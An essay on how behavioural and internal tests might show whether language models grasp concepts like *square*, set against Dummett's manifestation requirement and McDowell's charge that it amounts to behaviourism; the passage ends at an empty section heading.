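# Behavioural and internal tests of whether AI systems grasp concepts

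## What it means to test whether a system grasps a concept

A concept is what a thinker uses to think of things as being of some kind, such as squares, cats or debts. To grasp a concept is to be able to think with it, whatever that turns out to require. A teacher tests for this by setting a geometry exercise, and a psychologist may do so by giving a child a box of blocks. Researchers now also test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by predicting how a text continues. They can study both what a model does and what happens inside it as it does so. Philosophers were arguing about how much people's behaviour can show about their grasp of concepts well before language models existed.

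### Words, concepts and facts

The English word "square" and the French word "carré" express the same concept. A toddler who reliably finds the square block for the square hole may not know either word. Another child may chant "square" from a wall chart without knowing what it applies to.

Having the concept of a square is also different from knowing facts about squares. The diagonal of a square is about 1.41 times as long as its side, and plenty of people who have the concept never learned this. But they would need the concept to wonder about it, because they would be wondering about squares. Ignorance of such facts is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks the concept, and having memorised sentences about squares is also weak evidence that someone has it.

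An obvious way to get better evidence is to have the system sort shapes, but the result depends heavily on which shapes it is given. A device that counts corners will separate squares from circles perfectly but will also put every oblong in with the squares. The set needs oblongs (right angles, unequal sides), rhombuses (equal sides, no right angles) and some squares standing on one corner, which many people would call diamonds. Even a perfect sort cannot reveal which of two concepts the system is using if both fit the same shapes. "Four-sided figure with four axes of symmetry" fits exactly the same shapes as "square", yet a pupil could be surprised to learn that it does. *Concepts*, a survey of the philosophical literature by Margolis and Laurence (2023), reports the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's criterion that two concepts are distinct if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative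 thought into an informative one. These two concepts are distinct by that criterion, because it is uninformative to think that squares are squares but can be informative to think that squares are four-sided figures with four axes of symmetry.

Using the word "square" correctly requires more, because the speaker has to handle town squares and the square of seven as well as shapes. Defining it ("a figure with four equal sides and four right angles") is a weaker test than it may look, because a definition is the easiest thing to learn by heart. It may look like the best test because, on what philosophers call the classical theory, a concept is built from simpler concepts that state the necessary and sufficient conditions for falling under it, as *bachelor* is supposedly built from *unmarried* and *man*. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues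 (2026), describes language models that define an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then fail to apply it, in ways that no person who could give the definition would.

Grasping a concept also involves drawing inferences with it. Someone who knows what a square is can work out, from being told that one side of a square garden is ten metres, that the fence around it must be forty metres long. Someone who has only learned to label pictures of squares can't. People who have one of these abilities usually develop the others, so a teacher can get by with testing one or two. Nobody has shown that the same is true of machines.

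Philosophers also disagree about what a concept is, which matters for testing. Margolis and Laurence set out three main options. The first is that concepts are mental representations, something like words in an internal language. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this is now the standard view in cognitive science. The second is that concepts are abilities, so that having the concept *cat* might amount to being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. The third is that concepts are abstract objects, the meanings of words, which a thinker is said to "grasp". Margolis and Laurence point out that "grasping" here is a metaphor for a relation that still needs to be explained.

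A thorough enough test of performance examines a concept directly if concepts are abilities. If they are representations, performance is only an effect of the concept and might have other causes. Defenders of the ability view say that an inner representation is one more item whose significance needs explaining, so adding it doesn't help. Their opponents reply that abilities also need explaining, and that the best explanation will mention representations. Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer counts against that reply. It may make good sense to say the computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even though its programmers know that it contains no representation with that content.

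Whether a system thinks of something as square is a different question from whether it is conscious. Each needs its own evidence, and van Duijn and colleagues treat them separately.

### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones ("highest" might become "high" and "est"). The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, twelve or more in GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and a second step reworks each list separately. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given input. Activations depend on context, so the word "bank" gets a different list after "withdraw money from the" than after "swim to the river". The model uses the last layer's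 output to compute a probability for every token it might produce next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random, determine what each layer does to the lists. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run the model over a vast body of text, often trillions of tokens, and adjust the parameters so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. That is, they maximise the sum over all positions *i* of log P(uᵢ | the tokens before uᵢ; Θ), where uᵢ is the token at position *i* and Θ stands for the parameters. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each step is simply the next token. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses. The next stage uses feedback. People compare answers, and developers train a second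 model to predict these preferences, then adjust the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer can replace human preferences.

Training a model to predict the next word doesn't determine how it makes its predictions. After "The best pet is a", a model could predict "dog" from how often such words follow one another in its training text. It could also have formed an internal state that responds to dogs however a writer describes them, since that would lower its errors too. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this point against the view that models trained to predict words can only match surface statistics. They think the evidence from inside models has made that view increasingly hard to hold, but they also find that crude shortcuts remain alongside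 the more sophisticated mechanisms, so a single model may use a sophisticated mechanism on one task and a shortcut on the next.

A model's behaviour is its output. For a plain language model, that means text, and can reasonably include the probabilities the model gives to continuations it did not produce. Researchers use these probabilities to test models with too little training to answer a question in the required form. Some systems also take in or produce images. Others run inside a harness, a surrounding program that lets them search the web, run code or operate other software, and van Duijn and colleagues count these actions as behaviour too. Studies differ over whether to look only at the final answer or also at the steps along the way. The choice can matter when testing grasp of concepts, because a model that calls a geometry program to check its figures has shown that it can use the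 program, which may not be the ability the tester wanted to measure.

### Behavioural tests and internal tests

A behavioural test uses only a system's inputs and outputs. For example, a tester might give a model the corner points of a shape, in order, ask whether they form a square, and score the answers to a few hundred such questions. The points (0, 0), (2, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 2) form a tilted square. The points (0, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 2) form a rhombus with four equal sides but no right angles, so the correct answer is no.

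The method works on any system, even one whose internal workings are secret, and testers can give people the same questions for comparison. A good score supports the claim that the system responds, over the cases tried, as someone with the concept would. It doesn't by itself show that the system grasps the concept because, as van Duijn and colleagues stress, a system can also answer correctly by relying on a superficial cue or by recalling an answer from its training text. Testers therefore vary the questions. They might rotate the figure, list its corners in another order, or describe it in words without coordinates. Each change rules out some shortcuts, but the evidence remains indirect.

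A bad score also needs careful interpretation. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion under particular constraints. A child may fail a test because the wording confused her. A model may fail the corner-point questions because it makes arithmetic mistakes, even if it knows what a square is.

An internal test examines a model's activations and the computations that produce them. The tester records the activations while the model reads about squares and near misses, and looks for something in them that distinguishes the two. Van Duijn and colleagues separate two claims that such work can support. The first is that the activations encode the information, so a researcher could tell from them whether the figure is a square. The second is that the model uses the information, which the tester can support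 only by altering the activations and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. The second claim is stronger and has much less evidence behind it. These experiments need access to the model's parameters, so outside the companies that build the largest models, most have used small models and narrow tasks.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a fairly demanding standard. For the concept of a square, some internal state should respond to squares across very different presentations. It should respond most strongly only to squares, since otherwise it may be a state for four-sided figures in general. It should also affect what the model then says about squares. Correlation alone is weak evidence, because any system that compresses text well will end up with internal quantities that correlate with features of the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns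 that a mapping between internal states and some state of affairs does not show that the model represents that state of affairs. Two models can have internal states with much the same geometry while responding to different properties of what they read.

### Behaviour as evidence, and behaviourism

Nearly everyone who tests a mind relies on behaviour, but that alone does not make them behaviourists in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes several strict doctrines from a loose use of the word, which covers anyone who insists on behavioural evidence before accepting a psychological claim. Methodological behaviourists hold that psychology should study behaviour and leave mental states alone. Psychological behaviourists hold that stimuli, responses and learning histories explain behaviour without any mention of mental events. Analytical behaviourists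 hold that to say someone believes something is just to say how she tends to behave.

The analytical doctrine is the one that bears on grasp. In what follows, "behaviourism" means a restricted version of it, the view that facts about mind and meaning are nothing more than facts about behaviour, described without saying what any of it means. The description may mention only sounds, strings of symbols or movements in particular circumstances. We may say "She made the sound 'square' while facing the tile", but not "She said that the tile was square", because that reports what she meant.

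The claim that behaviour is our evidence for grasp differs from the claim that grasp consists in behaviour. Evidence for something is often distinct from the thing itself. For example, a positive blood test is evidence of an infection, but the infection does not consist in the test result. The step from the first claim to the second is nonetheless short and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes, in some ways appealing, because we learn words like "believe" and "desire" by learning what people who believe and desire things tend to do.

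Two old objections to analytical behaviourism carry over to concepts. One is that the behavioural translations keep needing mental words. My turning up at two o'clock shows that I believe I have a dental appointment at two only if I also *want* to keep it. In the same way, a child's pointing at a tile shows that she takes it to be square only if she understood the request and wanted to comply. A behaviourist might try to translate all the mental words at once, but that is a much larger task. The other objection is that behaviourism leaves mental states unable to cause behaviour. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, gives the example of Brad, who behaves jealously at the least provocation. We would ordinarily say that he does so because he feels jealous. But if his jealousy is just the tendency to behave like that, it can't cause the behaviour, since nothing causes itself.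 Likewise, if grasp of *square* is just a tendency to sort and label squares correctly, we can't explain the sorting by saying that the child has grasped the concept.

For machines, the difference matters in practice. If two models give identical answers, someone who treats behaviour as evidence can look inside them and conclude that only one grasps the concept. A behaviourist cannot draw that conclusion if the models would behave alike in every circumstance, not just on the questions they were asked.

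Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher of language, argued that grasp of a concept must show in behaviour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, he took from Wittgenstein the idea that to understand a word is to be able to use it correctly. His argument goes further than the claim that behaviour is good evidence of grasp, and it is disputed whether it commits him to behaviourism.

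This raises two questions for anyone testing a machine. The first is whether a test of grasp can avoid presupposing the concept. Whoever marked the corner-point questions had to know which figures were squares, and so used the concept to decide whether the model had it. Without the concept, the record would be a list of yeses and noes, and it is hard to see what would make that list a test for *square* in particular. The second question is when, if ever, testers must rely on internal evidence instead of behaviour. Internal evidence seems to raise the same marking problem, because a researcher who searches a model's activations for squares must first sort the inputs into squares and everything else.

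## Dummett's argument that grasp of a concept must show in behaviour

Dummett approached concepts through language because he thought an account of what it is to understand a language would also explain what it is to grasp the concepts the language expresses. He asked what a theory of meaning would have to include to provide that account, without trying to write such a theory himself. A theory of meaning, in his sense, gives the meaning of every word and sentence in one particular language, such as English.

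Dummett developed his argument in two papers titled "What is a Theory of Meaning?" (1975 and 1976), a 1978 Stockholm lecture titled "What Do I Know When I Know a Language?", and *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991), a book based on his 1976 Harvard lectures. The Stockholm lecture also appeared in Spanish, in slightly different form, as *Conocimiento práctico y conocimiento del lenguaje* (1978), and in French as *Que connaît-on lorsqu'on connaît un langage?* (2009).

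### The argument step by step

1. To understand an expression is to know what it means. A theory of meaning therefore has to be a theory of what speakers know when they understand their language.
2. Speakers can't have all of this knowledge in the form of statements. If the statements were in the language itself, speakers would have to understand it already. If they were in another language, we would have to explain how speakers understood that one, and so on without end.
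3. So at least some of the knowledge is implicit. Speakers have it although they can't state it on demand.
4. Saying that someone has implicit knowledge is empty unless we also say what would show that she has it.
5. Other people must be able to observe what shows it. Otherwise nobody could tell whether two speakers meant the same by their words, and language could not communicate thoughts.
6. So whatever belongs to understanding an expression must be something that a speaker can show in using it.

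Dummett's conclusion, known as the manifestation requirement, is that a speaker's grasp of a concept must show in how she uses the word for it. It follows that two speakers who would use "square" in the same way in every possible situation don't differ in their grasp of the concept.

The case against purely explicit knowledge is the easiest part of Dummett's argument to accept. Tsai, in *Can, or Should, Dummett Solve the Delivery Problem?*, calls it an argument from dilemma, because treating all understanding as explicit knowledge leads to either a circle or a regress. Someone might learn "square" from a definition that mentions sides and angles, and learn "side" and "angle" from further definitions, but not every word can be learned this way. The argument allows for plenty of explicit knowledge and rules out only that understanding consists of nothing else.

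Dummett's model for implicit knowledge was a chess player who has learned the game entirely from other people's corrections. Nobody has told her a rule, and she has never formulated one herself. Dummett thought we should still credit her with knowing the rules, because she would recognise them as correct if someone stated them, perhaps after some reflection. Her knowledge shows partly in her legal moves and partly in that recognition.

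Weiss (2002), in *Knowledge of the meaning-theory*, says the point of the manifestation requirement is that we must explain how such knowledge of a meaning would show before we attribute it to a speaker. It can show through recognition like the chess player's. Sorting shapes can't reveal whether speakers know "square" as a word for figures with four equal sides and four right angles or for four-sided figures with four axes of symmetry, because both descriptions fit the same shapes. But speakers might accept the first description at once and hesitate over the second.

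According to Gaifman (1996), in *Is the "Bottom-Up" Approach from the Theory of Meaning to Metaphysics Possible?*, Dummett accepted that speakers have to learn some words together, such as "red", "blue" and "green". He therefore didn't expect every word to have its own test. But he rejected holism, the more extreme view that understanding any sentence requires knowing the whole language. If holism were correct, it would be hard to see how any behaviour could show grasp of a particular concept.

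Dummett also had a broad notion of use. He adopted the German logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between a sentence's sense, or content, and its force, which is what the speaker does with that content. "They have a daughter" and "Do they have a daughter?" have the same sense but different force. A child who can only label squares has learned only part of the use of "square", because she can't yet ask whether something is square or carry out an order to find a square one. Use also covers how speakers settle disputes. People call a tile square at a glance, but if they disagree, they will check it with a ruler and a set square and accept the result. For Dummett, a word's meaning depends more on what speakers agree would settle the matter conclusively than on what ordinarily prompts them to say the word.

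The argument from communication is more contentious. Frege held that I can pass on a thought itself to you, but can only describe my sensations. But if my meaning *square* by "square" were a process inside me, and your understanding it were a process inside you, then the claim that we understand each other would be a hypothesis that matching processes occur in us both. Dummett argued that if nobody could ever establish this hypothesis conclusively, all communication would rest on faith, since I might always have attached different senses to my words. If you could establish it, by asking me to explain the word or by seeing how I used it on other occasions, he argued that my explanations and uses would already settle what I meant, and the hypothesis about inner processes would be unnecessary.

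The argument depends heavily on the word "conclusively". We know many things about other people on evidence that falls short of proof, and we don't call that faith. A critic could hold that understanding is an inner state that explains how people use words, and that their use of words is very good evidence for it. Dummett considered a view of this kind, on which understanding is a theoretical notion like those of physics. He objected that speakers understand consciously and don't merely react as they were trained to, the way someone acts on a post-hypnotic suggestion. He concluded that a theory of meaning has to explain what it is for a person to understand a particular utterance. Gaifman replies that we can treat conscious understanding as a theoretical notion and still distinguish it from trained reaction. He thinks that insisting on an explanation purely in terms of manifest abilities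 assumes much of what Dummett set out to prove.

Gaifman seems right about this step. Dummett gives good reason to think that a difference in understanding that could never show in behaviour would be useless for communication, but he needs a further argument to conclude that understanding consists in use.

### Modest and full-blooded theories

Dummett called a theory of meaning "modest" if it takes for granted the concepts that a language's basic words express and specifies only which words express them. A "full-blooded" theory also specifies what it is to have those concepts. He thought that only a full-blooded theory was adequate.

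Gaifman illustrates the difference with "red". One possible account is plainly modest: to understand the word, a speaker must grasp the concept *red* and know that the word applies to whatever falls under it. On another, she must know that "red" applies to red things and only to them. This is modest too, because she can know that only if she already has the concept, and the account leaves out what having it involves. On a full-blooded account, she accepts "This is red" in standard lighting when the thing is red and rejects it when it isn't.

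A theorist giving a full-blooded account uses the concept *red* to describe the speaker's behaviour, but doesn't mention the speaker's grasp of it. A reader who lacked the concept could not learn it from this account. Dummett's wording in 1975 suggested that a full-blooded theory should teach concepts to people who lack them, but by 1991 he was calling that demand exorbitant. John McDowell's charge of behaviourism against Dummett concerns how much of the speaker's thought such a description may mention.

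Dummett considered two existing proposals. The first was a translation manual, which the American philosopher W. V. Quine had discussed and which matches the expressions of one language with those of another. An English speaker can learn from a manual what "carré" means, but only because she already understands "square". The manual does not explain what her understanding of English consists in, so it is openly modest.

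Donald Davidson's proposal was more ambitious. He wanted to derive, for every sentence of a language, a statement of the conditions under which it is true. A small piece of such a theory might look like this:

- "Moses" denotes Moses.
- "Slept" is true of a thing if and only if that thing slept.
- A sentence that consists of a name followed by a verb is true if and only if the verb is true of what the name denotes.
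- Therefore, "Moses slept" is true if and only if Moses slept.

A finite list of such axioms can cover infinitely many sentences, which would help to explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before. But Dummett distinguished knowing that an axiom is true from knowing what it means, as Özaltun (2022) explains in *Should We Be Modest?*. Someone who has never come across the name "Moses" can tell from the sentence's form alone that "'Moses' denotes Moses" is true, without knowing who Moses is or being able to use the name. The same goes for an axiom stating that "square" is true of a thing if and only if it is square. She must already have the concept of a square to use the axiom.

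Davidson tried to close the gap by imagining a radical interpreter, someone who starts without knowing a language and tests a theory of it by observing which sentences its speakers hold true, and in what conditions. Dummett objected that people joke, speak ironically and play roles, so what they assent to is an unreliable guide to what they hold true. He also argued that an outside observer couldn't distinguish disputes about meaning from disputes about fact. If two speakers disagree over whether a slightly crooked tile is "square", they may disagree about its angles or about how exact the angles must be for the word to apply. But according to Gaifman, Dummett later saw a way to read Davidson's theory as full-blooded, by counting the evidence about which sentences speakers hold true as part of the theory itself.

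The manifestation requirement also led Dummett to anti-realism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view rests on the idea that to understand a sentence is to be able to recognise what would count as evidence for or against it. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, had been neither proved nor refuted when Dummett wrote. A realist holds that it is true or false regardless, and that it might be true even if no proof exists. Dummett doubted that any use of language could show that a speaker grasped such a possibility, since nobody could recognise that it obtained. He concluded that we have no guarantee that every sentence is either true or false, and so no right to assume "P or not-P" in every argument, as classical logic allows. Gaifman objects that the intuitionists, the mathematicians whose logic Dummett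 preferred, don't meet his standard either. They accept that 2^(2^100) + 1 is either prime or not because a finite calculation would decide it. But the calculation might need more steps than there are nanoseconds in the life of the solar system, and it is hard to see how anyone could manifest an ability that can be exercised only "in principle".

### Language as a code for thoughts

Dummett believed that anyone who settled for a modest theory of meaning was relying on a mistaken picture of language as a code. In this picture, people have thoughts made up of concepts and encode them in words, which their hearers decode, and they need language only because they aren't telepathic. If that were right, a theory of meaning could take concepts as given and list the words that encode them.

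One objection is that people couldn't have most of their concepts without language. Wittgenstein said that a dog can expect its master to come home but can't expect him to come home next Tuesday, because nothing the dog could do would show that expectation. Frege made a similar point about the concept *one*. A dog surely notices whether one dog or several are attacking it, but it probably has no idea that being bitten by one larger dog has anything in common with chasing one cat. Dummett agreed with both but warned against treating this as the main objection. His own objection would apply even if people had all their concepts before they learned any words.

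Dummett's argument starts by comparing a first language with a second. We can explain someone's command of a second language by saying that she can translate it into her first, which she understands. This explanation isn't circular, because translating doesn't require understanding. Dummett pointed out that a skilfully programmed computer might translate between two languages without understanding either. For a first language, the picture of language as a code replaces translation with "associating a concept with a word", and he asked what that could amount to. Someone who associates "square" with "carré" can say one when asked for the other, but she can't produce the bare concept in the same way. Dummett also thought it made no sense to speak of a concept coming into someone's mind when she hears a word. A mental image might come, but then we would have to ask what connects it with *square*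 and not with *tile* or *four-sided figure*. He made the same point about any inner representation that might stand between a concept and its verbal expression: "we still have the question what makes it a representation of that concept".

Dummett was willing to say that a child who has not yet learned to talk can have the concept *square*, in the sense that she can sort square things from the rest. When she later learns the word, she shows that she has connected it with her concept by calling square things "square" and withholding the word from other things. To explain her understanding of the word, we have to describe this new ability, and we would have had to describe the same ability if she had never sorted a block before. Her earlier grasp of the concept may well have helped her learn the word faster, but we still have to explain in full what her understanding of the word consists in.

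Dummett can accept that people have inner representations and that these cause them to speak as they do. He left such mechanisms to experimental psychologists, whose findings, he thought, might explain how we come to attach senses to our words but not what it is for a word to have a sense. He gave an example in which he was walking with his wife, stopped in the street and said that he had forgotten the address. He had that thought at that moment, but on his account nothing had to happen in him beyond saying the words, given that he knew the language.

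People who think concepts are mental representations can try to answer Dummett's question about what makes a representation stand for one concept and not another. They might say that an inner state represents squares because squares normally cause it, or because of what the rest of the system does with it. Dummett's remark shows that they need an answer, but not that they can't give one. He faced a parallel question about words and answered it by appealing to their use. It would take a separate argument to show that an inner state can't similarly get its significance from its use inside a system.

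### Martians and robots

Dummett applied his view to machines in the 1976 paper, in a passage that Block quotes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Dummett imagines a Martian who learns a human language, and a robot that behaves in just the ways essential to a speaker. He writes that we could attribute implicit knowledge of the correct theory of meaning to either with as much right as to a human being, "even though their internal mechanisms were entirely different".

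Under the manifestation requirement, everything that belongs to understanding can show in use, so a difference in mechanism that doesn't affect use can't be a difference in understanding. Block takes Dummett to mean that internal processing matters only so far as it affects actual and potential behaviour. Including potential behaviour makes the condition much harder to meet, because it then covers everything the robot would have done in situations that never arose, which a few hundred correct answers about squares could not establish.

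Block thinks Dummett is partly right. He imagines that we trade with Martians, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and then discover that their minds work differently from ours. One species might draw inferences directly from English sentences, for instance, while the other first translates them into an artificial language with a clearer logical structure. It would be chauvinistic to conclude that the Martians weren't intelligent. But Block argues that some differences in mechanism do matter, even between systems that would behave the same way in every circumstance.

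If Dummett was right, we cannot deny that a language model grasps a concept merely because it works by computing probabilities for the next token. Finding an internal state that responds to squares would not prove that the model grasps the concept either, because researchers would still have to explain what makes that state a representation of *square*.

Dummett's robot must do everything essential that speakers do with a language, whereas his translating computer, which understands nothing, does only a small part of it. The passage doesn't list what is essential, but a distinction of Dummett's that Gaifman describes would help to identify it. Understanding what deductions are about requires the ability to connect words with something outside language, as well as the ability to carry out the deductions correctly. Making that connection for "red" means applying the word to red things, and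 for "prime" it can mean doing a calculation, such as dividing a number by each smaller number above one. By this standard, a model that handles only text could show a grasp of *prime* fairly directly, but showing a grasp of *red* would be much harder. For *square*, it could work out answers from the corner points of a figure but couldn't pick out a square tile. Gaifman doubts that the distinction can be sharp, because the content of most concepts depends partly on their connections with other concepts, and those connections show in how people talk. If he is right, testers can't dismiss what a text-only model does with words as mere manipulation of symbols.

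### Speaking and swimming

If understanding a language is a practical ability, it may seem odd to call it knowledge. When we say that someone knows how to swim, we usually mean little more than that she has learned to swim and can do it. In the 1976 paper Dummett described a theory of meaning as a theoretical representation of a practical ability. Speakers don't consult the theory's propositions, but a theorist can use them to describe what speakers are able to do. In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* he even said that the theorist is "feigning to attribute" knowledge of the theory to speakers.

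Yet Dummett also insisted that speaking is not like swimming. In the Stockholm lecture he recalled a P. G. Wodehouse character who, asked whether he can speak Spanish, replies that he doesn't know because he has never tried. The same answer about swimming would be less absurd. A person who has never swum still knows what swimming is and can tell whether other people are doing it, so she can get into the water and try, and she might find that she can swim. A person who has never learned Spanish doesn't know what speaking Spanish is, so she has nothing to try. Dummett then imagined that Spanish sentences miraculously came out of her mouth without her knowing what they meant. He said that she would be able to speak Spanish but would not know Spanish.

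The woman in that case would presumably show her ignorance in what she did. She couldn't say in English what she had just said in Spanish, and if she had promised somebody a lift, she wouldn't turn up with the car. So the case is probably less awkward than it looks for the view that understanding must show in use.

Dummett explained the difference by saying that speaking is a rational activity. People speak with intentions, and according to Tsai, Dummett held that an intention in doing something always depends on knowing what one is doing. I can't mean to warn you with a sentence unless I know what the sentence means. An ability alone doesn't provide this knowledge, because people can often do things without knowing how they do them.

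This left him with a problem about implicit knowledge, which he called the delivery problem. Knowledge explains an ability only if it supplies the right information at the right moment, and by 1993 Dummett had admitted that nobody had explained how implicit knowledge does this. Gareth Evans suggested treating tacit knowledge as a set of dispositions, and Christopher Peacocke suggested treating it as information that the mind processes unconsciously. Tsai argues that Dummett couldn't accept either suggestion, because he held that knowing a language is more than having a practical ability and that the knowledge can't be unconscious.

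Interpreters disagree about how literally to take Dummett's talk of knowledge. Wright (1986) finds in Dummett the view that speakers really know the axioms of a theory of meaning and use them to work out what sentences mean. Tsai thinks Dummett meant such talk only as a way of making speakers' behaviour intelligible. Tsai recommends following Davidson and no longer ascribing such knowledge to speakers at all. When Mrs Malaprop, a character famous for choosing the wrong word, praises "a nice derangement of epitaphs", her listeners realise that she means a nice arrangement of epithets. No theory of English that they had in advance would have given them that meaning. Tsai's proposal removes the delivery problem, but it also gives up the first step in Dummett's argument, that a theory of meaning describes what speakers know.

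Dummett did not take that way out. He came to think that describing how understanding shows in the use of language does not give a full account of it. He wrote that understanding was more than a practical ability, and was "something exceedingly difficult to describe". He could say this and keep the manifestation requirement, because listing all the ways something shows need not explain what it is. But this view makes the robot passage harder to defend. If understanding is more than an ability, a robot with all of a speaker's abilities might still lack something, unless rational agency also shows in what a speaker does. Dummett would then have to say how rational agency shows, without describing the robot from the outset as a creature that means what it says.

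## The objection that Dummett's demand is behaviourism

A full-blooded theory has to explain what it is to have the concepts that a language's basic words express. McDowell (1987) pointed out in *In defence of modesty* that these concepts are whatever the words contribute to the thoughts people express with them. So a theorist explaining these concepts can't take the thoughts for granted, and has to start from some description of what speakers do. McDowell argued that no available description would serve Dummett's purpose unless Dummett was willing to be a behaviourist.

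### One utterance under two descriptions

A meaning-laden description of behaviour reports what someone said or thought, and so uses the concept in question. A meaning-free description, the kind behaviourists allow themselves, leaves out what the behaviour means. Heck's *Use and Meaning* presents McDowell's objection as a dilemma for anyone who holds that the use of words determines their meaning. If use is described in meaning-laden terms, the view is true but has no interesting consequences. If it is described in meaning-free terms, the view reduces meaning to behaviour, which few philosophers now find appealing.

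Suppose a tiler looks at a tile and tells her apprentice, "That is square." The meaning-laden description is that she said the tile was square. If that is true, she has the concept, since otherwise she would only have been mouthing words. But Dummett wanted to know what having the concept consists in, and we can't learn that from the description. If we add that she would say the same of other square tiles and deny it of oblong ones, we credit her with the concept again without explaining it.

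In the meaning-free description, the tiler made the sounds "that is square" while facing a tile with four equal sides and four right angles. The theorist may describe the tile this way because the description leaves open how the tiler thinks of it. We could also add what sounds she would have made in front of every other tile in the shop. McDowell objects that we still would not have described a rational activity, and Dummett himself insisted that speech is one. The apprentice might wonder why she spoke. Perhaps he was about to lay the tile in a row of oblongs and she wanted to stop him, or perhaps he had just botched a cut and she was being sarcastic. Both explanations start from the fact that she said the tile was square. If we say only that she made those sounds because she wanted to stop him, we leave out why those sounds would stop anybody.

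Heck, in *Reason and Language*, supports this part of the objection with an example adapted from the philosopher H. P. Grice. A professor recommending a student, Mr Jones, for graduate school writes only that he is punctual and has excellent penmanship. Readers will conclude that the professor has a low opinion of Jones by asking why someone who knew what the admissions committee needed would say only that, so they need to know what he said before they can begin. Grice thought the professor must want to convey his low opinion. Heck disagrees, because the professor may have been compelled to write and may hope that the letter does no harm. What he says still reveals what he believes, just as other things he does might.

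Heck also doubts that a meaning-free description would lead us to the right meaning. People seldom say that it is raining when everyone can see the rain, and they may have many reasons to say so when it isn't raining. Similarly, tilers don't say "That is square" of every square tile they handle. When people utter a sentence depends on their purposes, which a meaning-free description leaves out. Heck claims that there is no known plausible way around this problem, but doesn't claim to have proved that there couldn't be one.

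### Hearing what people say

McDowell thought that Dummett avoided meaning-laden descriptions because he had a mistaken picture of listening, in which a listener hears only sounds and has to work out from them what the speaker meant. McDowell compared this picture to the sense-datum theory of perception, which holds that we are directly aware only of our own sensations and have to infer from them that there are tables and lamps.

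His alternative was that competent speakers hear what other people say. If someone tells me that there are deer in the garden, I hear her say that there are deer in the garden, rather than first hearing a series of noises and then interpreting them. The apprentice likewise hears the tiler say that the tile is square, and would find it hard to hear her words as mere noise even if he tried. A visitor who knew no English would hear only the noise. On this view, people who know the language can hear the meaning of what is said without anyone having a full-blooded theory.

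This is also McDowell's answer to the charge that modest theories treat language as a code for thoughts. According to Özaltun, McDowell held that the charge would be fair only if thoughts were hidden behind the sounds. Like Dummett, he wanted to present speech as rational and to avoid making our understanding of one another a hypothesis about other minds. He argued that Dummett couldn't achieve either aim with meaning-free descriptions, because if all we get from other people is sounds, we can only guess what they think.

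McDowell seems to be right about what listening to a familiar language is like, but it is less clear how much follows from this. Heck gives the example of hearing someone mumble "I bought a –oat". The listener may tell from the context that the speaker meant a goat. But if a recording shows that the word was "coat", then the speaker said that he had bought a coat, whatever he meant. So what people say depends on which words they utter, and listeners know this, even though they rarely notice working anything out. Heck concludes that we can put our thoughts into words because we know what the words mean. Hearing what someone says can therefore be immediate and still depend on knowledge that a philosopher might want to explain.

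McDowell connected his account of hearing with the stronger suggestion that a child learning her first language is "becoming minded" in a way that the language can express, rather than finding a way to express states of mind she already had. Heck rejects this suggestion and thinks the rest of McDowell's view doesn't require it. A toddler might have thoughts about the shapes of her blocks before she can talk, and later come to hear other people's remarks about shapes as directly as McDowell describes.

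Another question is whether we can trust what we hear. McDowell imagined Martians whose language sounds like English and who would use it exactly as we use English in every possible situation, although some of its expressions mean something different. No amount of questioning could reveal that we had misunderstood them. Dummett would object that communication would then rest on faith. McDowell replied that a capacity can give us knowledge even if it would mislead us in some strange cases. I can know by looking that there is a lamp on the desk, although a good enough illusion would fool me.

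Heck finds this reply exactly right, and it seems to answer the worry about faith. But it doesn't explain what the difference between the Martians' meanings and ours would consist in. One could say that the Martians have different thoughts, but then that difference would have no effect on anything they said. Or one could deny that the case is possible, because a difference in meaning would always make some difference to how people were disposed to speak. Heck notes that someone can deny this possibility without believing that meaning consists in use. What speakers mean might explain how they use their words, and still never vary unless their use varied too.

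### Whether a suitable description is possible

Özaltun distinguishes a weak and a strong claim in McDowell's "Another Plea for Modesty", the sequel to his 1987 paper. The weak claim is that we ordinarily find speech rational when it is described in the ways Dummett ruled out, and that nobody has offered other descriptions that show it to be rational. The strong claim is that no such descriptions exist, so speech described in Dummett's terms would no longer be recognisable as the rational activity it is.

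The evidence for the weak claim is good. Dummett never produced a description of the required kind, and Heck, who defends his project, agrees that Dummett never worked out a position that adequately accounted for the rationality of speech. If that were all McDowell had shown, a supporter of full-blooded theories could keep looking for such a description.

McDowell supports the strong claim largely by asking what reason we have to think we could still make sense of speech after giving up the terms we ordinarily use to do so. Özaltun thinks this challenge shifts the burden of proof onto Dummett's side, which now has to produce at least one description that makes sense of speech without those terms. That seems fair, but the challenge doesn't prove that such a description is impossible.

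The strong claim also seems to assume that whatever explains the rationality of speech must itself make speech look rational, but explanations often don't work this way. A list of every pixel's colour in a photograph includes nothing about faces, but it settles whether the photograph shows one. A complete enough record of the tiler's sounds, movements and surroundings, including what she would have done in other situations, might similarly settle what she said, even if nobody could see from the record why it was sensible to say it. However, this defence would be of little use to Dummett. He wanted the theory of meaning itself to present speech as rational, and anyone who thinks a meaning-free record settles everything about meaning is at least very close to behaviourism.

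### What makes words mean what they do

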